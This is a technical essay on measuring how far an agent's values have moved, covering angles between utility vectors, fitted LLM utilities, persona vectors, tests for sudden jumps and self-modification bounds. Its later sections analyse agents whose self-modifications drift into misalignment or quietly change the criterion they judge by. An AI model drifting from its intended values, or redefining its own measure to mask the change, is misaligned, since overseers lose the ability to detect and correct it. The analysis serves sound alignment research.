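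*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem is training methods that leave the angles unconstrained, and that requiring all vectors to have length one removes the freedom to rescale. This helps someone who is about to train a model, but not someone who receives finished coordinates, because dividing by the length afterwards does not undo a stretch along one axis. The angles in the example above don't depend on length, and they still went from 12 degrees to 93.

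Another remedy is to measure differences relative to the spread of a reference population of agents. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the population's coordinates, we replace the product xᵀy in the cosine with xᵀΣ⁻¹y. Invertible linear changes of coordinates then leave the cosine unchanged, and exact duplicate coordinates no longer count twice if we use a pseudo-inverse of Σ. However, the distance now depends on which agents are in the population. Directions in which agents hardly differ, including pure measurement noise, also influence it as much as the directions in which they differ most.

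### Most pairs are nearly at right angles

Subtracting the mean from a value system over 1,001 outcomes leaves 1,000 dimensions, and dividing by the length gives a point on the unit sphere. If we fix one value system and draw another at random, with every direction equally likely, we can rotate the axes so that the fixed one lies along the first axis. The cosine of the angle between them is then the first coordinate of the random one. The squares of its 1,000 coordinates add up to 1 and by symmetry have equal averages, so each averages 1/1,000. Since the first coordinate averages zero, its standard deviation is √(1/1,000), or about 0.032, which corresponds to 1.8 degrees on either side of a right angle.

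| Outcomes | Standard deviation of the cosine | Random pairs within 4° of a right angle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.71 | 4% |
| 11 | 0.32 | 16% |
| 101 | 0.10 | 51% |
| 1,001 | 0.032 | 97% |

We therefore need to know the number of dimensions to interpret an angle. On the circle, 44% of random pairs are closer than 80 degrees. With 1,001 outcomes, fewer than one pair in ten million is that close, so two agents 80 degrees apart have a good deal in common. An angle of 90 degrees doesn't indicate conflict, since we should expect it between two agents with unrelated values.

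An agent can still lose a lot when another agent with unrelated values chooses the outcome. Suppose agent A picks its favourite among all 1,001 outcomes. If agent B's values are unrelated to A's, the choice is random by B's measure. With normally distributed utilities, B then loses on average half of the range between its best and worst outcomes. B would lose the whole range if its values were the opposite of A's.

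A claim that two agents are "far apart" becomes meaningful when we compare their distance with a reference distribution and report what share of comparable pairs are closer. That share depends on which pairs we count as comparable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared the preferences of language models, using random utilities as a baseline. They also had a language model imitate politicians. The simulated Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13, an angle of about 82 degrees. They were slightly more alike than random utilities, but they were the least similar pair of politicians, and correlations between other pairs went up to 0.98. Random utilities are a weak baseline because nearly everyone agrees on some outcomes, such as an asteroid strike. A population of similar agents is a more informative baseline, and repeated measurements of one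 agent show how much distance comes from error alone.

Real data also fill far fewer dimensions than they have coordinates. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) examines 385 directions that represent personality traits in a language model with 3,584 coordinates. Two principal components, the directions of greatest variation, account for 37% and 22% of the variance. If the traits pointed in random directions, each component would account for less than 1%. The standard deviation of the cosine between two traits is roughly the square root of the sum of the components' squared shares of variance, which is at least 0.43 here, compared with 0.017 for random directions. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore ordinary for these traits, though it would be very unlikely if their directions were random.

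### Many small random steps

Suppose an agent with preferences over 1,001 outcomes changes its values by 1 degree at a time, each time in a new random direction. Almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the line back to its original values. On average, each step multiplies the cosine of the angle between the agent's current and original values by cos 1°, so after k steps the cosine is about (cos 1°)ᵏ. The agent's values are about 10 degrees from the original ones after 100 steps, 31 after 1,000 and 77 after 10,000, and the angle then levels off near 90 degrees. If all the steps went in the same direction, 180 steps would completely reverse the agent's values.

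On the circle, the average cosine after random steps follows the same formula, but individual agents vary widely. After 10,000 steps of 1 degree to the left or right, an agent may be back where it started or hold the opposite values. With 1,001 outcomes, nearly every agent ends up within 4 degrees of the predicted 77 degrees, and the chance of it ever drifting back to where it started is negligible.

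Because the distance from the starting point levels off, it can't distinguish an agent that has taken 50,000 steps from one that has taken 500,000. Both are at about 90 degrees. Steps of this kind practically never take an agent to 100 degrees or more, so an angle that large is evidence that the changes had a common direction or occurred in only a few dimensions. If a self-modification rule can alter an agent's values only within a single plane, those values change as they would on the circle, however many outcomes there are.

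### Which dimensions matter

A person might object to any change in ten of their values, such as wanting there to be less suffering, but not mind changes in ninety others. Their values could then change a lot without the result being bad by their own standards. Suppose these values are 100 coordinates of equal size. Replacing the ninety unimportant ones with random values gives an expected cosine of 0.1 between old and new, an angle of 84 degrees. Replacing the ten important ones instead gives a cosine of 0.9, an angle of 26 degrees. The unweighted angle is therefore much larger for the harmless change. Giving each important coordinate nine times the weight of the others makes both angles 60 degrees. Giving it 81 times the weight makes the angle 26 degrees for the harmless change and 84 degrees for the other.

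If the person doesn't mind losing the ninety values, it is unclear in what sense they hold them. Some may be only means to other ends. Others may be weak preferences, which a utility function already represents by small differences. If the ninety coordinates are a third the size of the ten, for example, the two changes are again at 60 degrees without weights, and adding weights would count the weakness of these preferences twice. People also hold some values only for themselves. Someone may want to keep reading novels and not care whether their descendants do. A single coordinate for "literature" combines these two things, and using separate coordinates would remove some of the need for weights.

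Other measures are harder to fix. One is the share of two people's combined list of values that only one of them holds. Two people with the same ten values are at distance 0, but if one of them gains ninety trivial values, the distance rises to 0.9.

The remaining weights can come from the agents, a designer or data. If each agent supplies its own, the distance from A to B under A's weights may differ from the distance under B's, so the measure is not symmetric, as with regret. An agent that rewrites its values may also rewrite its weights. A designer can avoid both problems by fixing the weights in advance, but the distance then depends on what the designer cares about. Weights can also be derived from data, for instance by emphasising the directions in which a population varies most. This method gives almost no weight to a value that everyone shares, even though losing it might be the worst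 change.

An analyst who knows the agent's future choices can use regret to help set the weights, as in the case with three outcomes. Otherwise, the analyst can only publish the weights before measuring and check whether other plausible weights change the order of the agents.

### When the agent's concepts change

So far the old and new values have concerned the same outcomes. But when an agent replaces its model of the world, the new model may not contain the outcomes the agent cared about. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent whose goal depends on the movement of atoms, and who then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects. The agent has to translate its utility function into the new model before using it, and we need such a translation to measure the distance between its old and new values.

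De Blanc gives the example of an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end, so its utilities from left to right are (0, 0, 0, 1). It then learns that there are five squares. The most natural translation of its goal is still to stand at the right end, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). De Blanc allows that a more strained translation might have the agent stand one square short of the end, (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), since the corridor is longer than it expected.

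Suppose the agent's new goal is to stand at the right end of the five squares. Its values have moved 0 degrees under the first translation and 104.5 degrees under the other, because two goals that each single out a different square have a cosine of −1/4 after subtracting the means. The two squares here are neighbours, but goals that single out squares at opposite ends would be no farther apart, because the angle compares squares one by one and does not account for which ones are close together.

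Gradual preferences are less sensitive to the choice of translation. If the agent's old utilities were (0, 1, 2, 3), de Blanc's translation method gives about (0, 1, 1.5, 2, 3), while extending the even spacing gives (0, 1, 2, 3, 4). These two translations are only 8 degrees apart.

His method looks for two maps between the models. The first, φ, assigns each state in the new model a probability distribution over states in the old one, and the second does the same in the other direction. Through these maps, each model should be able to simulate the other and predict the same sensory input. A computer search adjusts both maps to reduce the total error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as one probability distribution approximates another less well. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to. In the best of ten runs, the new right end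 corresponded to the old one, and the new middle square was split about evenly between the two old middle squares.

The maps also show how much the translation loses. An old middle square, translated to the new model and back, returns to itself with probability about 85%. For the middle square of the longer corridor, this probability is only 28%.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. It requires the agent's sensors and possible actions to stay the same. It also deliberately uses only the structure of the models, not the names of states, so it can fail to give a unique answer. If a and b in the running example looked alike and led to the same things, swapping them would fit as well as matching each to itself. The translation of u could then be either u or v, giving a distance of 0 or 10.4 degrees.

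Comparing values over sensory input would avoid translation. In the corridor, the agent sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, so the old and new goals both become "see the right end" and the distance between them is 0. But this scheme can't express the goal "one step short of the end", because that square looks the same as the other middle squares. De Blanc rejects the scheme because designers care about the world itself, and an agent's input is only a proxy for it. A distance across a change of concepts should therefore come with the translation used to compute it and, if several translations are reasonable, with the range of distances they give.

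### Utilities fitted to forced choices

Researchers have represented the values of language models in more coordinates than those of any other system. Mazeika and colleagues used one coordinate per outcome. They wrote 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, a program selected the pairs that would be most informative.

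They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome x varies from one question to the next around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 500 means represent the model's value system. The fit improved with the size of the language model, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. The cosines between different models' utilities also rose with scale, so larger models had more similar values.

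These utilities pass the first of the four tests for a distance, which is that equivalent value systems are at distance zero. This holds if the utilities are compared by correlation, as in the paper's robustness checks, and not by the cosine of their raw values. They also do fairly well on measurement error. In two versions of GPT-4o, the fitted means correlated strongly across seven languages and across changes in wording, labels and context. Estimation is feasible because it needs only answers to questions, so it works even for models whose internals are secret.

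It is much less certain that the distance tracks what would be lost. In open-ended questions, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models also work harder for outcomes with higher utility. The utilities they fitted for seven newer models predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit. They asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, promising that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won a competition. Judges who didn't know about the promise preferred the text written for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Directly asking the models to make an effort raised the figure to 76.8%.

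Promising to fund something harmful made the texts worse than promising nothing, with a win rate of 40.5%, so the models did not simply ignore the promised outcomes. The result doesn't refute the fitted utilities as a summary of choices, but it does mean that a small distance between two models predicts similar answers to questions of this kind, and not necessarily similar conduct.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise language models' numerical judgements about a person's preferences. If these judgements are consistent, the difference between what the person would pay for two items should equal the payment that makes them indifferent to swapping one item for the other. The study concerns models' estimates of other people's values, so it bears only indirectly on the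 models' own.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) treats cycles in a model's choices as a sign that the model has several rankings, rather than as noise, as earlier work did. If a model does have several rankings, fitting one utility function to its choices repeats the mistake of averaging utilities. A model that answers by u half the time and by an opposite ranking, w, the other half would look indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues found that models often express indifference by always answering "A" or always answering "B", whichever option has that label. Averaging over both orders of the options turns this into a 50% chance of choosing either one, so the fitted means can't distinguish an indifferent model from one with two opposite rankings. Several answers from the same conversation might distinguish them, if the model keeps to one ranking throughout.

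### Directions in a model's activations

The other approach uses a language model's activations, the lists of thousands of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in these activations that correspond to traits such as "evil" or "sycophantic". Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues describe the method in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) and adapt it to models that have not yet learned to follow instructions. They prompt the model to show the trait and then its opposite, with 100 responses per trait, and use a second model to discard responses that don't show the intended behavior. The persona vector is the average activation for the responses that show the trait minus the average for those that show its opposite. Adding a positive multiple of this vector to the activations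 while the model writes makes the trait stronger.

They extracted these vectors at 17 points during the training of a model called OLMo-3. The vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of training. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, an angle of more than 70 degrees, but they still changed the finished model's behaviour in the intended way. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 is far above chance, so the early and late directions have much in common. Still, a large angle between two directions doesn't imply a large difference in their effects on behaviour.

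Directions for different traits also overlap. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.601 between the directions for "nervous" and "careless". Strengthening "nervous" raised "careless" by 18% as much. Adding up differences trait by trait would therefore count some changes twice.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped characters instead of single traits. They had three language models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. Between 4 and 19 principal components, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variation between roles. The main component ran from fantastical characters to roles close to the models' usual helpful assistant. They measure how far a model has drifted from its normal character by the distance along a similar axis. Measuring along a single axis misses any change at right angles to it.

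Activations in different models have no shared coordinates, so comparing the models requires a translation, as does comparing values after a change of concepts. Lu and colleagues compared how the same roles were arranged along each component. For the main component, the correlation between any two models was above 0.92. For the third, it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's arrangement was nearly unrelated to either of theirs.

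Activation directions fail the test of equivalence because a linear change of coordinates can alter the angles between them without changing the network's behaviour. They pass the test of estimation only for those with access to the model's internals. The evidence on measurement error is mixed. Moskvoretskii and colleagues obtained working vectors for "evil" from character descriptions, dialogues and stories, but each format brought out different aspects of the trait.

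Steering shows that the directions affect behaviour, which has not been shown for fitted utilities. But no result links the angle between two models' directions to what one model would lose by letting the other choose. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of openly available models, found that predictions from the geometry of 32 trait vectors reached rank correlations of only about 0.6. It recommends screening models by their responses to prompts first, then using the vectors to confirm the results.

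## Telling gradual drift from sudden change

If an agent updates its values in separate steps, every change is strictly speaking a jump, because there is no shorter interval in which to find a smaller change. Observing an agent at separate moments doesn't settle whether its values drifted or jumped either. Aït-Sahalia and Jacod (2009) point out in *Testing for jumps in a discretely observed process* that, without further assumptions, such observations fit both a path that moves smoothly between them and one that stays still and then jumps.

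Telling drift from a jump therefore requires a stated scale. Drift is a series of steps that are each small on that scale, and a jump is a single step that is large on it. We can base the scale on the agent's choices. The agent with u is about 5 degrees from the border where its favourite outcome changes from a to b, so for this agent a 1-degree step is small and a 10-degree step is large.

### Three definitions of gradual change

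We can call a change gradual if every step is smaller than the stated size, if the expected step is smaller than that size, or if the probability distribution over the agent's values moves by less than that size at each step, measured by Wasserstein distance. Each condition is weaker than the one before. The second is weaker than the first because the expected step can't exceed the largest step. The third is weaker still because the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average movement that turns one distribution into the next, and the agent's own steps are one way to make that change, so the distance can't exceed the expected step.

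The table shows three agents that go from u to w in 100 steps. The expected steps are forecasts made at the start.

| Agent | Largest step | Expected step | Movement of the distribution per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| turns 1.8° at every step | 1.8° | 1.8° | 1.8° |
| switches once, at a random step | 180° | 1.8° | 1.8° |
| draws u or w anew at each step, with the chance of w rising by one percentage point | 180° | up to 90° | 1.8° |

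On a scale of 2 degrees, the agent that turns steadily meets all three definitions. The agent that switches once fails the first, and the agent that keeps redrawing its values meets only the last. This last agent reverses its values about 33 times along the way, yet at every step its distribution is the same as that of the agent that switches once.

The expected step also depends on what the forecaster knows. If the agent that switches once still holds u after 98 steps, it has a 50% chance of switching at the next one, so the expected step is now 90 degrees.

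Research on concept drift, which is change over time in the data that a learning program receives, mostly uses the definition based on distributions. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) calls a change gradual if the distributions at any two moments a period ν apart differ by at most μ. The user chooses both numbers. The period matters because small steps can add up to a large change. An agent that turns 1.8 degrees per step in the same direction stays within a limit of 2 degrees per step, but breaks a limit of 5 degrees per ten steps.

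The word "gradual" has other meanings in this field. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses it for a transition in which an old and a new pattern coexist and the new one becomes more frequent, as with the agent that keeps drawing anew. It calls a single pattern that evolves continuously "incremental". Webb and colleagues call the mixture "probabilistic drift", and reserve "incremental" for change that never moves back towards its starting point or away from its end point. A report that an agent's values changed gradually could therefore describe an agent that repeatedly switched between old and new values.

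A slowly moving distribution is enough for forecasting averages over many agents. Noise at a threshold can provide only that, since each flip is still 180 degrees. Anyone who depends on a single agent needs a limit on the size of every step. Even with this limit, the agent's choices do not change gradually, because an agent that turns steadily from u to w switches its preference between a and c in a single step.

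### The resolution test

To test whether an agent's values changed gradually or suddenly, we can record them at shorter intervals. Suppose the values move 10 degrees over ten steps, either by 1 degree at every step or all in one step. The table shows the largest change between successive recordings.

| Interval between recordings | Steady drift | One jump |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10° | 10° |
| 5 steps | 5° | 10° |
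| 2 steps | 2° | 10° |
| 1 step | 1° | 10° |

As we shorten the interval between recordings, the largest recorded change shrinks under drift, but a jump stays the same size. The largest change under drift stops shrinking once the interval is one step, and would still be 1 degree if we recorded the values ten times per step. So on a small enough scale, this agent also jumps.

If the steps have random directions, the largest recorded change shrinks more slowly, roughly in proportion to the square root of the interval. It also varies by chance, so a moderate jump can be hard to recognise. Aït-Sahalia and Jacod developed a formal test for this situation in stock prices. They raise the size of every recorded change to the fourth power, add up the results, and repeat the calculation with the interval doubled. The test statistic is the second sum divided by the first.

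Fourth powers make a few large changes outweigh many small ones. If the path contains a jump, the jump dominates both sums and the ratio approaches 1 as the intervals shrink. If the path is continuous and random, doubling the interval doubles the variance of each change, which quadruples the average fourth power. There are half as many changes, so the ratio approaches 2. The theorem assumes that some randomness is always present. Perfectly steady drift would give a ratio of 8, because each change doubles, its fourth power grows sixteenfold, and there are half as many changes.

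For example, suppose an agent takes 100 random steps with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Adding one 10-degree jump lowers the ratio of the expected sums from 2 to about 1.1, but a 3-degree jump lowers it only to about 1.8. The test also needs a lot of data. For a continuous path with constant variability, the formula of Aït-Sahalia and Jacod gives the ratio a standard deviation of about √(53/n) for n recorded changes. This is 0.7 for 100 changes, which is too large to tell 2 from 1 reliably, and 0.07 for 10,000. In their simulations of price paths without jumps, with 780 to 23,400 recordings a day, the test with doubled intervals gave a false positive in 3.5% to 4.6% of cases, close to the intended 5%.

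The ratio works best when the evidence for jumps is spread over many recordings, so *Adaptive Test for Jump* (2026) combines it with a statistic based on the most extreme changes. This second statistic is more similar to the largest recorded change in the table.

Aït-Sahalia and Jacod note that a jump in values with many coordinates must appear in at least one coordinate, so one can test each separately. This works less well for an agent with preferences over a thousand outcomes. A jump spread evenly over 1,000 coordinates moves each by only about 3% of the jump's total size, and 1,000 separate tests at the 5% level would give about 50 false alarms. Applying the test to the distance between successive value systems avoids both problems, although the theorem about the ratio does not cover such distances.

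A record without jumps shows only that none occurred while we were watching. Ruling out future jumps requires knowledge of the self-modification rule.

### Measurement noise

Errors in measuring values can look like jumps. Suppose an agent's values never change, but each recording has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Every recorded change is then the difference between two errors, with a standard deviation of 1.4 degrees however short the interval is. The largest recorded change grows when we record more often, because more recordings give more chances of a large error. It is typically about 2.6 degrees among ten changes and almost 5 degrees among 1,000.

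Noise can also look like drift, because it makes the values seem to move a little at every recording. Smoothing the data can make drift and sudden change even harder to tell apart. If we replace each recording with the average of the last ten, a 10-degree jump becomes ten steps of 1 degree, exactly like the steady drift in the table.

With enough data, noise is recognisable because the size of its changes doesn't depend on the interval. Doubling the interval halves the number of changes but leaves their average fourth power the same. Aït-Sahalia and Jacod show that the ratio therefore approaches ½, whether or not the path contains jumps. If the noise is small and the intervals are only moderately short, the ratio stays close to 1 or 2 and the test still works.

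We can check a software agent more directly by saving a copy of it and measuring the copy's values many times without letting it update, so that any variation is measurement error. A recorded change much larger than this variation is evidence of a jump, especially if later recordings confirm it. But if we require confirmation, we will miss cases where an agent reverses its values for one step and then changes them back.

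### Path length and displacement

Webb and colleagues distinguish the magnitude of a change, which is the distance between its start and end, from its path length, which is the sum of the small distances along the way. When an agent's values change, we can call the magnitude of the change the displacement. By the triangle inequality, the path length is never less than the displacement.

| Change on the circle | Largest step | Path length | Displacement |
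|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps of 1° in one direction | 1° | 100° | 100° |
| 100 steps of 1° in random directions | 1° | 100° | typically 10° |
| one jump of 100° | 100° | 100° | 100° |
| from u to w and back | 180° | 360° | 0° |

Random steps partly cancel, so typical displacement grows with the square root of the number of steps. A displacement far below the path length is therefore a sign of wandering or reversal. But displacement equals path length for both steady drift and a single jump, so telling those apart still requires knowing the size of the largest step.

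The measured path length depends on how often we record the agent's values. If we record the agent with random steps only every ten steps, its path length averages about 25 degrees instead of 100. Noise increases the measured length, so the agent above whose values never change would appear to travel about 1,100 degrees in 1,000 recorded changes. Reports of path length should therefore include the recording interval and an estimate of the noise.

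Webb and colleagues call a very brief departure, such as one from u to w and back, "blip drift", and report disagreement about whether a learning program should adjust to it. Ignoring a blip may be sensible for a program that predicts tomorrow's data. But if an agent can take an irreversible action in a single step, a blip is as dangerous as a lasting change, and measuring only displacement would miss it.

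Rare jumps can dominate the average displacement. Suppose an agent keeps u but has a 0.1% chance per step of switching permanently to w. The chance that it has switched after 100 steps is 9.5%, so its mean displacement is about 17 degrees. A hundred random steps of 1 degree produce a mean displacement of only 8 degrees (the table gives 10 because it reports the root mean square). An agent that drifts this way and can also jump ends up about 24 degrees away on average, although nine out of ten such agents never take a step of more than 1 degree. Goertzel names rare extreme events as one reason why a system that usually becomes more stable might not do so in expectation.

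### Comparing two histories

Suppose two agents both jump from u to w, one at step 50 and the other at step 51. Their histories are nearly identical, but the largest distance between them at any moment is 180 degrees, the same as if the second agent had never jumped.

The Skorokhod distance allows for small differences in timing. Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015) use it in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric* to check whether two models of a control system behave alike. They argue that a moment-by-moment comparison gives large distances for systems that engineers would consider close, for instance when one component reacts with a slightly irregular delay.

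The calculation uses retimings, which stretch some parts of one history's timeline and compress others without changing the order of events. Each retiming has two costs, the largest shift in time and the largest difference in values that remains after the shift. The distance is the smallest value that the larger of these costs can take:

S(x, y) = min over retimings r of max(largest |r(t) − t|, largest d(x(r(t)), y(t))).

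Some histories have no single best retiming, and the minimum is then a limit that retimings can approach. For the two agents, shifting one history by one step makes it match the other exactly. If one step counts as much as 1 degree, the distance between the histories is 1.

That exchange rate is a choice, and Deshmukh and colleagues note that other weights only change the scale. If a step counts as 10 degrees, the distance is 10. If a step counts as 200 degrees, shifting adds more to the distance than it removes, so the distance is again 180. The exchange rate should reflect how much harm a delay can do. Two agents that must agree at every moment need the pointwise distance, because one could undo the other's work during a single step of disagreement. The Skorokhod distance is better for judging whether two agents change in the same way.

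The distance also separates jumps from drift. Suppose that one agent jumps from u to w while another turns from u to w by 1 degree per step over 180 steps. Halfway through its turn, the second agent is 90 degrees from both u and w. The first agent only holds u or w, so no retiming can bring the histories closer than 90 degrees. This works only if we treat values as constant between updates. Deshmukh and colleagues join their samples with straight lines, which suits physical signals but turns a jump into a very fast drift. Suppose we join the recorded angles this way, count a ten-step shift in timing as only 1 degree, and place the jump midway through the second agent's turn. The distance then falls from 90 degrees to about 8.

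The Skorokhod distance can be large when two agents make the same overall change in different numbers of jumps. If one agent goes from u to w in two 90-degree jumps, one step apart, and another goes from u to w in a single jump, the distance between them is 90 degrees, even though they differ for only one step. An average over time would give this difference little weight.

Suppose two histories are made of straight segments and compared by straight-line distance. Checking whether the Skorokhod distance between them is below a given limit then takes time proportional to the number of segments in one history, times the number in the other, times the number of dimensions. Deshmukh and colleagues reduce the work by considering only retimings that match nearby segments. The resulting measure can overstate the distance and no longer obeys the triangle inequality.

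### Agents that choose imperfectly

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent's later policies will serve its original utility function as well as its first policy did, but their theorem requires the agent to choose perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens when the agent chooses imperfectly. It uses the version of the same model in which the agent chooses its next policy. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts future utility by a factor γ per step, so its total discounted utility is at most 1/(1 − γ).

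They call an agent an ε-optimizer if its choice is worth at most ε less than the best one, counting all discounted future utility. They prove that for an agent that begins as an ε-optimizer, the expected loss from step t onwards, compared with returning to its first policy, is at most

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

A loss of δ that begins at step t counts as γᵗ⁻¹δ when measured from the start. The agent may lose at most ε measured from the start, so γᵗ⁻¹δ ≤ ε, and dividing by γᵗ⁻¹ gives the first limit. The second limit is the largest possible loss.

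The bound on an agent's loss grows faster when the agent discounts the future more heavily. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agent can collect at most 10. The bound starts at 0.01 and grows tenfold about every 22 steps, so it allows a total loss after about 66 steps. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the agent can collect at most 100, and the bound allows a total loss after about 917 steps.

Tětek and colleagues also construct an agent whose loss comes within a factor γ of the bound. In the running example, this would be an agent with u that picks a for 66 steps and then c forever. The agent switches from each policy to the next, and this chain is acceptable under the first policy because a disaster that starts at step 67 lowers discounted utility by less than 0.01.

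The loss in this example grows smoothly, but the agent's behavior changes all at once. At step 40, for example, the agent still picks a every time, and its remaining future is worth less only because the collapse is closer. The resolution test would find no change in its choices before step 67. The paper calls the result gradual misalignment, which describes the expected loss but not necessarily anything an observer can see.

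The bound also holds only on average over the agent's possible futures. An ε-optimizer may adopt a policy that fails completely after a very unlikely event, because the event's low probability keeps the expected loss below ε. If the event occurs, the agent loses almost everything from then on, however small ε is.

Limited knowledge has a much milder effect. Tětek and colleagues show that if an agent chooses perfectly, but by a utility function that is wrong by up to ε at each step, its loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, this limit is 0.2, and it is the same at every step. If the agent's utility function is right but its probabilities for the next percept are wrong by up to 0.01, the limit is about 1.65. Using the wrong discount factor also causes a loss that doesn't grow with time. These agents judge every modification by the same slightly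 wrong standard and choose perfectly by it, so no later policy is worse than the first by that standard.

How worrying the result is depends on its assumptions:

- As in the original model, self-modification is unlimited and has no direct effect on the world.
- Nobody corrects the agent, and its utility function doesn't reward or punish modifications.
- The agent is separate from its environment and runs indefinitely.
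- The bound describes the worst case. Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will perform this badly, and suggest studying random errors as well.

The limit ε applies only to the agent's first choice. Tětek and colleagues suggest that values can drift even if the error is bounded at every step, but this depends on how one measures the error. If every policy in the chain were within ε of the best when evaluated at its own step, the loss at that step could never exceed ε. In the worst case, the first policy is within ε when evaluated at the first step, but it chooses successors that are not within ε when evaluated at theirs.

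How much the result matters also depends on the reason for the discount factor. An agent that truly cares less about later steps has lost almost nothing by its own standards. The result matters to a designer who cares about the distant future and added the discount only to make the agent's calculations manageable. For that designer, keeping the initial error tiny provides almost no protection after a hundred steps.

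### When one modification makes the next more likely

Large changes can also build up if each modification makes the agent more willing to accept another. Suppose the agent with u accepts modifications of up to 5 degrees for some small advantage, such as faster decisions, but would refuse to move any further from u. Its successor measures the next 5 degrees from its own values and finds them equally acceptable. After 36 such modifications in the same direction, u has become w, although every agent in the chain kept to its limit.

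The change is faster if the modifications also weaken the agent's reluctance to change. If each one raises the limit by 10%, the steps are 5 degrees, 5.5 degrees, 6.05 degrees and so on, and 16 of them add up to almost 180 degrees. From the ninth onwards, each step is larger than 10 degrees. On that scale the change begins as drift and ends in jumps, so anyone judging the risk from the early steps would underestimate it.

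An agent with u that foresees where the chain leads will count the later losses against the first modification and refuse it. The argument therefore applies only to an agent that misjudges how its successors will choose, or one that discounts their choices heavily, like the ε-optimizer above. Misjudgement is plausible when the successor is more capable than the agent predicting it, and the error may not show until many modifications later.

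A long chain of modifications is not always a mistake. An agent with conflicting values may revise some of them to fit the others and approve of the result at every stage. Neither path length nor displacement distinguishes this process from a loss of control.

A metagoal that limits the pace of change would not prevent the chain of 5-degree steps, because each step is within the limit. A limit on the total distance from u would stop the chain after the first step, but only if every successor keeps a record of u and still enforces the limit.

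## When the agent also changes how it compares values

Every distance so far depends on choices, such as how much weight each outcome gets, and an agent's values can influence those choices. An agent that changes its values may therefore also change how it compares them. Suppose the agent changes its values from u to (1, 0.1, 0), a move of about 50 degrees when all three outcomes count equally. If it then decides that outcome c doesn't matter and gives c no weight, its old and new values become equivalent, and the distance between them is zero by its new measure.

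*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) sorts self-modifications by depth. Some change a local rule, some change the mechanism that controls such rules, and the deepest change the criterion the system uses to evaluate things. Dropping the weight on c changes the criterion. The paper treats depth as independent of whether the system represents what it is changing, so an agent can also change its criterion without representing that it is doing so, and without planning to hide a change from itself.

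### Value systems that score one another

*Values Form a Shifting Landscape (and why you might care)* starts by using each value system to score every value system, including itself, on how desirable it would be to adopt and keep. The scores under an agent's current values form a landscape whose peaks are the values the agent would most like to have. When the agent's values change, the landscape changes too.

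In a reply to a commenter, the essay's author writes this as a function f: V × V → ℝ, where V is the set of value systems and f(x, y) is the score that x gives to y. The commenter, drocta, asks in *drocta comments on Values Form a Shifting Landscape* whether V can exist if a value system includes its opinions of all the others. It can't if V must contain every possible combination of opinions, because there are always more functions from V to the real numbers than members of V. But a smaller V can exist in which each member has one opinion of each member. drocta also suggests building the space in levels, with values at the bottom, then values about those values, and so on. A value system's opinion of another then combines the scores that each level gives to the level below.

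For the running example, let f(x, y) be the expected value, measured by x, of the outcome that an agent with values y picks from the three. This equals the highest value x assigns to any of the outcomes minus the regret, so f is asymmetric, as regret is. For example, f((1, 0.1, 0), v) is 0.1, but f(v, (1, 0.1, 0)) is 0.9.

We can still get a pseudometric from asymmetric scores by defining the distance between two value systems as the largest difference between the scores they assign to the same third one. If all utilities run from 0 to 1, u is at distance 0.1 from v, 0.8 from (1, 0.1, 0) and 1 from w.

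With these scores, no agent can prefer another's values to its own, but the essay allows for agents that do. Its characters Leela and Morty both eat meat and would both rather be vegans. If they became vegans, Leela would be glad and Morty would regret it. Both approve of the change beforehand, so an agent's approval in advance doesn't tell us whether its successor will agree. To find out, we need the successor's scores for both the old and the new values.

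Scores from different value systems can't be compared directly, because each system's unit is arbitrary. This is a problem for one aim the essay considers for the future of our values, which is to find stable values that score as high as possible by their own standard. Multiplying a value system's scores by ten would make it a better candidate without changing any of its preferences. The essay also considers looking for stable values that score as high as possible by our current ones, which avoids this problem but makes our current values the final standard.

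### Approved steps to a rejected end

In the essay, a value system is a stable point if every small change to it is a downgrade by its own standards. If scores depended only on closeness, so that f(x, y) was minus the angle between x and y, every value system would be a stable point and no agent would choose to change. An agent will choose to change its values only if it wants something other than to stay close to its present ones.

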